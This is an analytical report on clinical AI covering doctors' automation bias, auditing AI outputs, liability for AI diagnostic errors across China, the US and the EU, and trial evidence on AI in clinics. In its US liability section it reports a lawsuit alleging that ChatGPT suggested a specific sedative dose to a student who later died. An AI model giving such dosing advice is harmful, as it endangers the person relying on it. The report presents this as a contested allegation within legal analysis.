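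Citations increased automation bias, but they also reduced disuse, the rejection of correct advice. Doctors who started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one in 77% of cases when a citation seemed to support it, and in 34% when none did.

Explanations have failed to help in other studies too. *AI Consilium* reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the study by Xu and colleagues, doctors did best with a prediction and no explanation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. A box around a suspected haemorrhage does this because the doctor can look inside it, but a fluent paragraph about why a drug suits the patient may not.

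### Warnings that direct attention

Doctors might check more effectively if they knew which outputs most needed checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 doctors trained to use AI. The doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating three other language models gave the recommendation. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

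That is a worthwhile gain from a simple measure, but a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors even less careful. A system that gives no answer when its confidence is low carries a similar risk. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding these answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more disease. Some apparently took the lack of an answer to mean that nothing was wrong.

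Software can also do some of the reviewing. Wu and colleagues had AI systems check one another's treatment plans and found that this could reduce harmful errors, particularly when the systems came from different companies and so made different mistakes. The benefit depended on a strong system making the final decision, since a weak reviewer, whether a doctor or a program, can make good work worse.

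### Samples, limits and logs

A hospital can audit a sample of outputs slowly instead of checking all of them quickly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 doctors used AI to draft 7,545 notes. The doctors evaluated 356 of the notes (4.7%) for invented content, omissions and other errors, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for potential harm.

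A random sample of that size will usually find common problems but often miss rare ones. If 1% of notes contained a serious error, a sample of 356 would have a 97% chance of including at least one. If only 1 in 1,000 did, the chance would be 30%. Sampling is therefore better suited to measuring a system's performance than to protecting each patient.

Hospitals should also measure how accurately their doctors review the system's output. The researchers in Pakistan measured how well doctors resisted errors by planting the errors themselves. A hospital could similarly add a few photographs with known grades to the queue, attach a wrong grade to each, and remove them before they reach any patient's file. This would show what share of errors its doctors catch. Adding expert-checked photographs with correct grades would show how often doctors change a correct grade to a wrong one.

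The case for limiting how many outputs a doctor may approve is based more on arithmetic than on trials. Wu and colleagues argue that reviewing a high volume of AI recommendations case by case is neither scalable nor "cognitively sustainable", but they did not test different workloads. A sensible limit would vary by task, and a hospital could set it by planting errors and finding the pace at which its doctors start to miss them. A limit alone would not be enough, since doctors with plenty of time also miss errors.

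Even less direct evidence supports making doctors record why they accepted an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, which gives some reason to expect that doctors who must justify a decision will check more carefully. Chanda and colleagues recommend testing systems that require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. But the doctors in their study had to judge every citation before deciding, and still deferred to the system when a citation looked convincing. If asked for a reason, they might well have written that the textbook supported the answer.

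A log would be more useful if it recorded the doctor's first answer, the software's answer, the final decision and the time spent. In the van driver's case, it might show that the doctor graded the photograph as healthy, saw the software's flag and changed the grade four seconds later. An auditor could then ask what the doctor saw in that time.

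## Who answers when the decision is wrong

Defenders of the doctor's signature can admit that doctors miss many of the software's errors and still want doctors to sign. Somebody has to answer to the patient after a mistake, they argue, and software cannot. Their argument has four steps:

1. A wrong diagnosis or prescription can do grave harm.
2. Patients therefore need someone who can be made to explain the decision, pay compensation and stop doing harm.
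3. Courts and regulators can question, fine, suspend or imprison a licensed person, and they can do none of this to software.
4. Therefore a licensed person must make each diagnosis and authorise each prescription.

The American consumer group Public Citizen states the third step: "No software application holds a medical license." In its *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (July 2026), 11 organisations urged the federation to press state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until their legality, safety and accountability had been reviewed.

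The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth does not follow from them. The first three show that a person or organisation must answer for each decision, not that a person must make it. A railway company pays when a faulty signal causes a crash, although no employee chose the colour of the light. Similarly, the laboratory director answers for thousands of potassium results without seeing them. Defenders of the fourth step need to show that only the person who made a decision can explain it, pay compensation for it or prevent the next mistake.

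When a doctor at an English NHS hospital makes a wrong decision, the patient normally claims against the organisation that runs the hospital, and the doctor rarely pays anything. Few doctors could personally afford to compensate someone for going blind.

A company may also be better placed to prevent the next mistake, because it can correct a program in every clinic at once. A regulator that suspends a careless doctor protects only that doctor's patients. But a fault in the program may have harmed patients in every clinic before anyone noticed it.

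The argument is much stronger for explanation. An eye specialist can describe what they saw in the van driver's photograph and why it did not worry them. The company can produce the program's score, its threshold and its test results, but often cannot explain why this photograph got that score. Doctors' explanations have limits too, since a doctor who approved 400 results that day is unlikely to remember the driver's.

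### Malpractice, product liability and discipline

The law can hold someone responsible in three main ways. One is a malpractice claim, in which a patient sues a doctor or hospital for negligent care. The patient generally has to prove that the care fell below what a reasonably competent professional would have provided, and that this caused an injury. A wrong diagnosis alone is not enough, because competent doctors also misread photographs.

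Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, often without proof that anyone was careless. But a program can be wrong without being defective. A company that advertises a sensitivity of 90% has disclosed that its program misses one diseased patient in ten, and it could argue that the van driver was one of them.

Professional discipline protects future patients but does not compensate injured ones. A licensing body can warn, retrain, suspend or strike off a doctor even if nobody was hurt. Prosecutors deal with the worst failures. Under China's Criminal Law, medical staff whose gross irresponsibility kills a patient or seriously damages the patient's health face up to three years in prison.

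These systems can treat the same mistake very differently, as an English case about an eye test shows. In 2012 the optometrist Honey Rose missed swelling of the optic nerves in an eight-year-old boy, who died five months later from a build-up of fluid in the brain. A colleague had photographed the boy's retinas that day, but Rose did not properly examine the back of his eyes. A jury convicted her of manslaughter in 2016. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction a year later, because the risk of death would have been obvious only to someone who had done the examination. Her professional regulator later suspended her.

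If software had cleared the boy's photographs by itself, there would have been no optometrist to prosecute or suspend. A device regulator could have ordered the company to withdraw the program, and the family could have sued. Whether that would have been enough depends partly on how much one values punishing an individual. Even in this case, the criminal courts did not uphold the punishment in the end.

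### One missed case in three legal systems

Suppose a program clears the van driver's photograph but misses fragile new blood vessels in a blurred part of it. A year later the vessels bleed, and the driver loses most of the sight in one eye.

Wherever the driver sues, causation will be a problem, because the eye might have failed even with prompt treatment. The Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a large American trial of laser treatment in the 1970s, gives an idea of the odds. Within two years, about 26% of untreated eyes with high-risk disease suffered severe loss of sight, compared with about 11% of treated eyes. If the treatment itself blinded nobody, it would have saved 15 of every 26 eyes that failed without it:

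(26 − 11) ÷ 26 = 58%

That just meets the "more likely than not" standard that American courts usually apply. For milder disease, where prompt treatment makes less difference, the driver could lose even if the program was obviously wrong. The defendant could also argue that the driver would never have gone to the specialist.

#### China

In China the driver would normally claim against the clinic first. You Yunting, the Shanghai lawyer, told Lü and colleagues that a hospital relying on an AI reading is liable to the injured patient. The hospital can then seek repayment from the staff at fault, or from the supplier if the algorithm, the model or its training data were defective. China has no liability rules specific to AI diagnosis, so courts apply the general ones.

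Legal Daily describes two kinds of liability. Under the first, for medical damage, the Civil Code makes the clinic pay if its staff were at fault. Experts would study the photograph to judge whether a competent doctor would have seen the vessels, or at least noticed the blur. The Code presumes fault if a hospital loses or falsifies medical records, so a clinic that kept neither the photograph nor a record of the doctor's decision would be in a weak position. You Yunting expects judges to pay close attention to records.

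The second kind covers defective medical products. The driver could claim from either the maker or the clinic, and a clinic that paid could recover the money from the maker. Under an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, defendants who deny liability must prove that the product was not defective. This should help a driver who has no access to the software, but the commentators in Legal Daily still want clearer rules on the burden of proof when an algorithm errs. They also think the division of responsibility becomes unclear if the software in effect makes the decision instead of assisting with it.

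The clinic could make its doctor repay the money only if the doctor acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A doctor who signed without opening the photograph might well meet that test, and might also be punished for failing to examine the patient before signing. A doctor who looked carefully but missed the vessels probably would not meet the test for repayment.

#### The United States

American malpractice and product law varies by state. If the clinic used an autonomous program, no doctor misread the photograph, so the driver would have to argue that the clinic was careless in choosing or running the program. That would be difficult if the FDA had authorised the program for patients like the driver, but easier if the driver had already been diagnosed with retinopathy and was therefore not covered by the authorisation.

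The driver could also sue the maker. American courts have often been unsure whether software is a product, because product liability developed around physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed past an early challenge. Lü and colleagues describe another lawsuit, in which the parents of a 19-year-old Californian student accuse OpenAI of defective design. The parents say ChatGPT warned their son about mixing drugs but still suggested a specific dose of a sedative, and that he died after taking drugs and drinking alcohol. OpenAI denies the allegations, and the court has not yet decided the case.

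Neither chatbot was an authorised medical device, and authorisation can limit a patient's ability to sue. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. The autonomous retinal programs reached the market by less demanding routes, so patients can probably bring more claims against their makers.

#### The European Union

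The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. Makers are liable for defects even if nobody proves they were careless. This includes defects introduced by an update and defects left in place because the maker failed to supply a necessary update.

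The driver would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the program was defective. It must presume the same if the program broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of injury.
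- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the driver need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The driver's best argument may be that the program should have rejected the blurred photograph, not that it should have spotted the vessels. This argument would be stronger against a program that accepts every photograph, as RetinaLyze did in the Danish study, than against one that tells the technician to retake the photograph.

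Under the directive, if a defective program and a careless doctor both contributed to the injury, the maker still owes the driver full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor. National negligence law governs claims against the doctor or clinic. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help patients and others prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

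| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely first defendant | The clinic | The clinic, the maker or both | The maker for a defect, the clinic or doctor for negligence |
| Help with proving the case | The defendant must disprove a product defect | Varies by state | Disclosure of evidence and presumptions |
| The doctor's part | Must confirm the result; may have to repay the clinic after gross negligence | May have none if the program is autonomous | Does not reduce what a liable maker owes the driver |
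| Main uncertainty | How carefully a doctor must check | Whether the program counts as a product | Whether an expected miss counts as a defect |

In all three systems, the driver might prove the reading was wrong and still receive nothing if nobody was negligent and the program performed as advertised. A doctor's signature does not change this. Denmark reduces this risk by separating compensation from discipline. Its public scheme pays patients if an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury or if equipment failed, without requiring them to show that anyone deserves punishment.

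### Developers that insure their software

Some developers have offered to answer for their programs. The company behind IDx-DR accepts liability by contract and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, Abràmoff, has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for its errors when a clinic uses it properly. A family doctor who buys such a system usually cannot grade retinal photographs, so blaming that doctor for a wrong grade would make little sense. Doctronic, the company in Utah's renewal pilot, also says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

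In 2019 the AMA adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses and insure against it, a position that a leading developer shares.

The cost need not be prohibitive. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people and misses 30, and that one missed case in 100 leads to a payment of $300,000. The average cost would be:

(30 × 0.01 × $300,000) ÷ 10,000 = $9 per person screened

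These figures are assumptions, and an insurer would struggle to find better ones because so few patients have used autonomous systems. If one missed case in ten led to a payment, the cost would be $90 and the business might not survive.

A company that promises to accept liability will not necessarily pay for every missed case. The patient normally still has to show that the company is legally at fault or its product defective, and the promise covers only proper use. Malpractice insurance often covers only claims made while the policy is in force, but a patient may discover the damage years after a false all-clear, when a small company could have closed. Regulators who accept insurance as a substitute for a doctor's accountability should therefore require cover that outlasts the company.

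### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, wants states to license companies to practise medicine through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) examines the September version of the institute's model law, the AI Clinical Services Act, which resembles ALEC's proposal in name and aim. Under the bill, a licensed company could run "fully autonomous" AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a person supervising each case. A patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with the company.

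In principle, this answers the accountability argument, because the patient would have someone to sue and the state could fine the company or withdraw its licence. A new company would receive a provisional licence for two years and move to a full one when its performance matched that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

Other parts of the act would make the company harder to hold to account:

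- If the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence on the strength of its own sworn statement.
- An advisory board appointed by the governor would have to approve, by a two-thirds majority, any rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do.
- Companies in the state's test programme would benefit from a cap on damages for harm such as pain and suffering.
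- The company would name a doctor as medical director, but that doctor would not automatically be liable for the AI's output.

Utah's draft law is stricter on one of these points because it would bar the state's pilot agreements from waiving malpractice liability. Versions of the Cicero act failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice" to license the providers, and it included penalties.

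*Nonalgorithmic* argues that a doctor's licence binds a person who can be asked to explain a choice, whereas a licence under the Cicero act would bind a company while software made the choice. The criticism is fair, but lawmakers could remove the act's damages cap and make the medical director answer for the system, as a laboratory director does. That would weaken the objection but not remove it, because the director still could not say what anyone had thought about the van driver.

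Company licences would also clash with the older restrictions many American states place on the "corporate practice of medicine". Under these restrictions, businesses owned by people who are not doctors may not practise medicine or control doctors' clinical decisions. *AMA Strengthens Opposition to Corporate Practice of Medicine* (Memphis Medical News, 2026) reports that the AMA strengthened its support for such limits that year and wants licensed physicians to keep ownership and clinical control of medical practices. The concern behind the limits, that owners may put profit before patients, applies at least as much to a company whose software makes the decisions.

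### How the AMA would divide responsibility

At its November 2026 meeting, the AMA adopted a policy that only humans may be licensed as physicians. Its governance framework for autonomous systems, published a month earlier, refers to licensure for AI. The two are compatible because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, a footnote in the framework defines such a licence as permission to work "in a defined clinical capacity", not to practise medicine. Under the framework, an AI system should earn this permission through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance.

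The AMA is therefore more open to autonomous software than the slogan "Not AI" suggests. It could accept licensing a program to screen for retinopathy, but not licensing one as a doctor.

On 29 October the AMA published a brief on liability that would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the brief's main complaint is that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and use is beyond their control. The table applies the brief's division to the van driver.

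| Party | What it answers for | A mistake that would be its responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What it designs and builds | The program cannot recognise blurred photographs |
| Clinic or hospital | Where and how it uses the program | Managers buy a camera that the program was not tested with |
| Doctor | The clinical judgement they can "meaningfully exercise" | The doctor sees a haemorrhage and ignores it |

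This division is sensible because it makes each party pay for what it could have prevented. Cases with several causes will be harder. Perhaps the program was poor at recognising blur, the clinic had bought a cheap camera, and the doctor had 72 seconds. Each defendant would blame the other two, and the driver might need to sue all three.

The brief also implies that the required signature will not always give the patient an extra person to hold to account. If doctors answer only for judgements they can meaningfully exercise, they do not answer for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. For those errors, the patient has to rely on the developer or the hospital, just as if no doctor had signed.

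### The state medical boards

State medical boards license and discipline American doctors. The boards' national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), can recommend rules but cannot impose them. In a report on the ethics of AI, the FSMB (2024) concentrated on doctors who use AI and emphasised education, human accountability, and patients' consent and privacy.

By 2026, several states were considering AI systems that might act without a doctor. In response, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) created a workgroup in May to draft recommendations or model guidelines, announced in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (FSMB, 2026). On 8 December, the federation called for closer oversight and clearer accountability for AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. *Medical boards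 group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that the federation wants to hold these tools to the standards expected of doctors, which could have major consequences for the companies that build them.

State boards may have trouble applying that principle. A board can discipline a doctor by suspending the doctor's licence, but most AI companies have no medical licence to suspend. Some states would probably need new laws before their boards could investigate a company, demand its records or order it to stop.

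### Blame without control

A required signature can make a doctor take the blame for errors the doctor could not realistically have caught. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company that made it.

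This objection challenges the claim that a signature gives the patient someone who answers for the decision. If the doctor had neither the time nor the information to judge the result, the signature only gives the patient someone to blame, and the people who chose the threshold and set the doctor's workload may escape attention.

Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* reports on a JAMA Health Forum article that describes a "no-win" position for doctors, who are expected to rely on opaque tools and still be fully accountable for the outcome. An AMA brief on state policy raises the possibility of liability both for using AI and for not using it.

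In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded that, under traditional malpractice law, a doctor who uses AI is generally liable only for an injury that results from departing from standard care. A doctor who ignored good but unusual advice from the AI would usually not be liable, while one who followed bad and unusual advice would be. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which protects patients from the software's strange errors but leads doctors to ignore some of its best suggestions.

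Reading images may create the opposite incentive. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| Missed condition | Sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI had found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

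The participants read short descriptions instead of hearing evidence in court, so real juries might be less harsh. But a radiologist who knew of these results would have good reason to accept doubtful flags. Fear of a lawsuit could add to the automation bias that the doctor's review was supposed to correct.

Defenders of the signature can correctly point out that the law does not punish doctors for every error they sign. A malpractice claim fails if a competent doctor would have missed the same vessels, and in China the hospital pays first. But a doctor can still go through years of litigation or a disciplinary inquiry before being cleared. Defenders who make this argument also concede that the doctor does not really answer for errors of this kind.

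They can also argue that personal responsibility gives doctors a reason to resist bad working conditions. A doctor whose licence is at risk may refuse to sign 400 results a day or demand a better camera, and a hospital cannot easily replace everyone who refuses. This is probably the best reply, because it explains how a signature could prevent harm as well as assign blame afterwards. The argument holds only if doctors can refuse without losing their jobs. A junior doctor in a county clinic may be unable to, especially if the clinic bought the software to process more patients.

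A third reply is to keep the signature but shift more of the liability away from the doctor. The AMA has long wanted this, and its 2023 principles called for limits on doctors' liability for using AI, according to Imaging Technology News. On a panel reported by Medical Economics, one speaker told doctors that they were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also wanted the law to force developers to disclose what their tools can do. Doctors can do a little to protect themselves. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues advised them to learn when an algorithm deserves confidence, press hospitals to vet products before buying them and check what their malpractice insurance covers.

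Lawmakers could also make each signature cover only what the signer controlled. The software company would vouch for the accuracy of the driver's grade, the clinic for the camera and the time it allowed for review, and the doctor for examining the driver and deciding what to do. If the driver later lost an eye, a court could start from those three statements instead of assuming that the doctor named on the form controlled everything.

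## Whether the limits are justified: safety, access and professional interest

Dividing responsibility in this way could help the van driver get compensation after a mistake, but it doesn't settle whether mistakes are rarer when a doctor makes the decision. Defenders of the limits think doctors make fewer mistakes, because a doctor can examine the driver and because one faulty program can harm patients in every clinic that uses it. Critics reply that patients suffer while they wait for a signature, and that doctors have a financial interest in keeping the work.

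### What the record leaves out

A doctor who sees the driver can test the feeling in the driver's feet, notice a limp, or ask again when an answer sounds doubtful. Software usually has only what someone has typed in, photographed or measured. The doctor may therefore make a better decision because of the extra information, even if the program reasons better from the same facts.

Given the same facts as doctors, AI reasons very well. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients* describes a test on the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston, published in *Science* in April 2026. A preview version of OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, outperformed practising doctors when both worked from the written notes alone. When patients had just arrived, it named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for a doctor. *Microsoft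 says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reports that a newer Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) predict from such results that AI alone will soon do better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing long-term illness. They rely partly on a review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI and made them worse when the AI was better.

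They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. If they are right, China's rule that a doctor must confirm the reading of an image makes sense for scans, but its ban on AI prescriptions will eventually harm patients.

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for doctors, points out that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations. In one of those simulations, Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, chose appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 encounters, compared with 37% for primary-care doctors. Two of the four authors also have money at stake. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

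An AI that is given a written case starts with much of the work already done. Before researchers tested o1 on the Boston records, nurses and doctors had questioned the patients, taken their blood pressure and decided what to write down.

### Four studies in working clinics

Researchers have begun to test AI on real, unedited patient cases. Two of the largest studies were at Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have about three years of training and may diagnose and prescribe. Some of these officers received AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record during the visit and display a green, yellow or red light. The officers had to read a red warning but could ignore the advice.

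*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The researchers worked mainly for Penda and OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later randomised trial, led from a Kenyan research institute. Between April and July 2025, the researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients, and checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

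*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tests the competence argument most directly. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and wrote a plan, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patients and rated both plans without being told which was which. For 59 patients, university doctors also rated the plans from the notes alone.

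In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had AMIE interview 100 patients in Boston up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it, but never had to.

| Study | Judged from the notes | Judged from the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | 3.8% did not feel better with AI, 4.3% without; the gap could be chance |
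| Agweyu and colleagues | Diagnoses and treatment plans more often appropriate with AI | Treatment failed in 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without; no clear difference |
| Abaluck and colleagues | University doctors found 16 percentage points fewer plans with errors after AI feedback | Doctors who had examined the same 59 patients found 4 points fewer, which could be chance |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the doctors'; doctors' plans more practical and cheaper | AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 90%; no comparison of recovery |

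The notes improved in both Kenyan studies, but patients did not clearly do better. In the randomised trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimate favoured AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely in clinics like these, though a small one is possible.

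One explanation is that 98% of the patients recovered without a treatment failure, which left little to improve. Another is that the clinical officers often did not follow the advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the clinical officers fully followed only about 20%.

Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor who replied to Emanuel and colleagues, thinks medicine's long experience of trying to improve quality is a reason for caution (Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*). People who work on quality distinguish the process of care, such as a correct plan, from its outcome, such as whether the patient lives, because care that follows accepted practice can still kill patients. In the 1980s, American doctors gave flecainide and similar drugs to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats.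 A trial published in 1989 found that 7.7% of patients taking flecainide or a related drug died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. Reviewers reading the patients' notes would have seen accepted treatment and an improved heart tracing.

In Kano, the health workers liked the AI's advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But its recommendations were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them, and the health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Judged against laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, the advice led to fewer pointless malaria tests but more pointless tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it did not help the health workers find more of the people who had these conditions.

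These results support the view that a doctor who has met the patient knows something important that isn't in the notes. They don't prove it, because the university doctors had more training than the clinic doctors and may have been right to rate the AI's advice more highly. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The university doctors may have understood the long-term risk better, or the clinic doctors may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

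Missing facts were also only part of the problem in Kano. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. Better models should close more of that gap. GPT-4o was already old when the Kenyan results appeared, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger.

The Boston doctors had an advantage in the comparison with AMIE, because they received its transcript and list of possible diagnoses before they saw the patient. The patients were also relatively easy to interview by computer, because the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental-health complaints, and required participants to use English and a device other than a phone.

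Xi (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that the tests and referrals language models recommended in 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those doctors recommended, which may matter to anyone who pays for care. Emanuel and colleagues cite a different system that reached correct diagnoses more often, with testing costs about 19% lower. The cost probably depends a great deal on the system and its instructions.

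A pilot trial offers more encouraging evidence about prescribing. It randomly assigned 60 people with newly diagnosed heart failure to ordinary care or to an AI assistant whose advice nonmedical staff delivered every two weeks. After 12 weeks, the AI group were closer to the recommended drug treatment and had fewer hospital admissions. Sixty patients are too few for a firm conclusion, and the regular contact may have helped as much as the advice.

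AI did not treat patients by itself in any of the four larger studies. In Kenya the clinical officers made the decisions, in Kano the advice never affected treatment, and in Boston AMIE's treatment plans went only to the researchers. The studies weaken the claim that AI advice reliably makes patients better, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if AI prescribed alone.

### The same error in every clinic

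A program makes the same mistakes each time it reads the same photographs. If two doctors each miss 10% of diseased retinas, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. A program that misses 10% will still miss 10% after a second run. In practice doctors' misses overlap, because some photographs are hard for everybody, but a second doctor usually catches more than a second run of the same software.

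Gu, Meng and colleagues (2025) are enthusiastic about AI doctors, but in *The AI doctor will see you soon* they regard this as the most important problem to address. They also describe the corresponding advantage, that an improvement to one copy can pass immediately to all the others, but offer no data on which effect is larger.

The answer depends largely on how soon someone notices the fault. Suppose an online service renews 10,000 prescriptions a day, and an update causes it to wrongly approve an extra 2%. That would be 200 unsafe renewals a day, or 1,400 if the company noticed after a week and 18,000 if it noticed after 90 days. A doctor with the same fault who handled 40 renewals a day would need seven working years to reach 1,400. But it would take 250 doctors to match the service's volume. If all of them had the fault, they would do as much harm each day, and nobody could correct them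 all overnight.

An American case illustrates both sides. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, and programs of this kind affected about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that the program rated Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients. It used predicted medical costs to measure illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. Correcting the error would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 18% to 47%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted illness, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

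A doctor reviewing one patient at a time could hardly have found that fault, because each score looked plausible alone. The researchers found it by comparing thousands of patients. This favours auditing over individual signatures as a defence against repeated errors. But somebody has to carry out the audit. Hundreds of American hospitals had a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of it in 2021. The program had missed two-thirds of the cases at their hospital.

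Doctors can also make the same mistake together, as they did with flecainide, but a new medical habit takes years to spread, which gives researchers some time to discover that it is harmful. A company can update a program everywhere in an afternoon. Releasing each update to a few clinics first would give researchers some of that time.

### What waiting for a signature costs

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, while the richer countries of the OECD average 3.9, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Suppose each person needs four prescribing decisions a year and only doctors may make them. With 250 working days a year, the workload would be:

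(4 × 1,000) ÷ (0.3 × 250) = 53 decisions per doctor per day

At five minutes each, those decisions would take more than four hours. With 3.9 doctors per 1,000 people, each doctor would make about four a day, which would take 20 minutes. A rule that is a minor inconvenience in Germany could take up half of every doctor's day in a poorer country.

Kenya reduces this burden by letting clinical officers prescribe, so a shortage of doctors is also an argument for licensing more people. Reaching a clinician doesn't guarantee good care, however. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of the deaths that health care could prevent in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient, and patients' antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents, so software that supports these clinicians could be worth having even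 if its benefits are small.

In the United States the shortage is less severe, but many people still go without treatment. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) summarises a workshop that PHTI, an American health-technology institute, held for health systems, insurers, developers and investors. About 120 million American adults have high blood pressure, and only about one in four has it under control, although effective drugs are usually cheap. Getting an appointment is one obstacle. A 2025 survey by the recruitment company AMN Healthcare found that new patients in 15 large American cities waited an average of 31 days to see a doctor.

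Published figures on what it costs patients to wait for a prescriber's signature are scarce, but a rough estimate is possible. A 2016 review by Dena Ettehad and colleagues, covering 123 trials, found that lowering systolic blood pressure by 10 points reduces major events such as heart attacks and strokes by about a fifth. Suppose 10,000 people with untreated high blood pressure each have a 2% yearly risk of such an event, and treatment starts three months late:

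10,000 × 0.02 × ¼ × 0.20 = 10 extra events

On these assumptions, software that treated all of them immediately would do more good than harm if it caused comparable harm to fewer than 1 in 1,000. A three-day delay would lead to only about a third of one additional event. The estimate somewhat overstates the software's benefit, because the drugs take time to have their full effect.

The access argument therefore depends heavily on how long the patient must wait for a doctor's signature, which need not require an appointment. If software has already questioned the driver and checked recent blood tests, a doctor elsewhere might approve the metformin within minutes. The argument is weak where an online doctor is available, but strong where no qualified person can respond for weeks.

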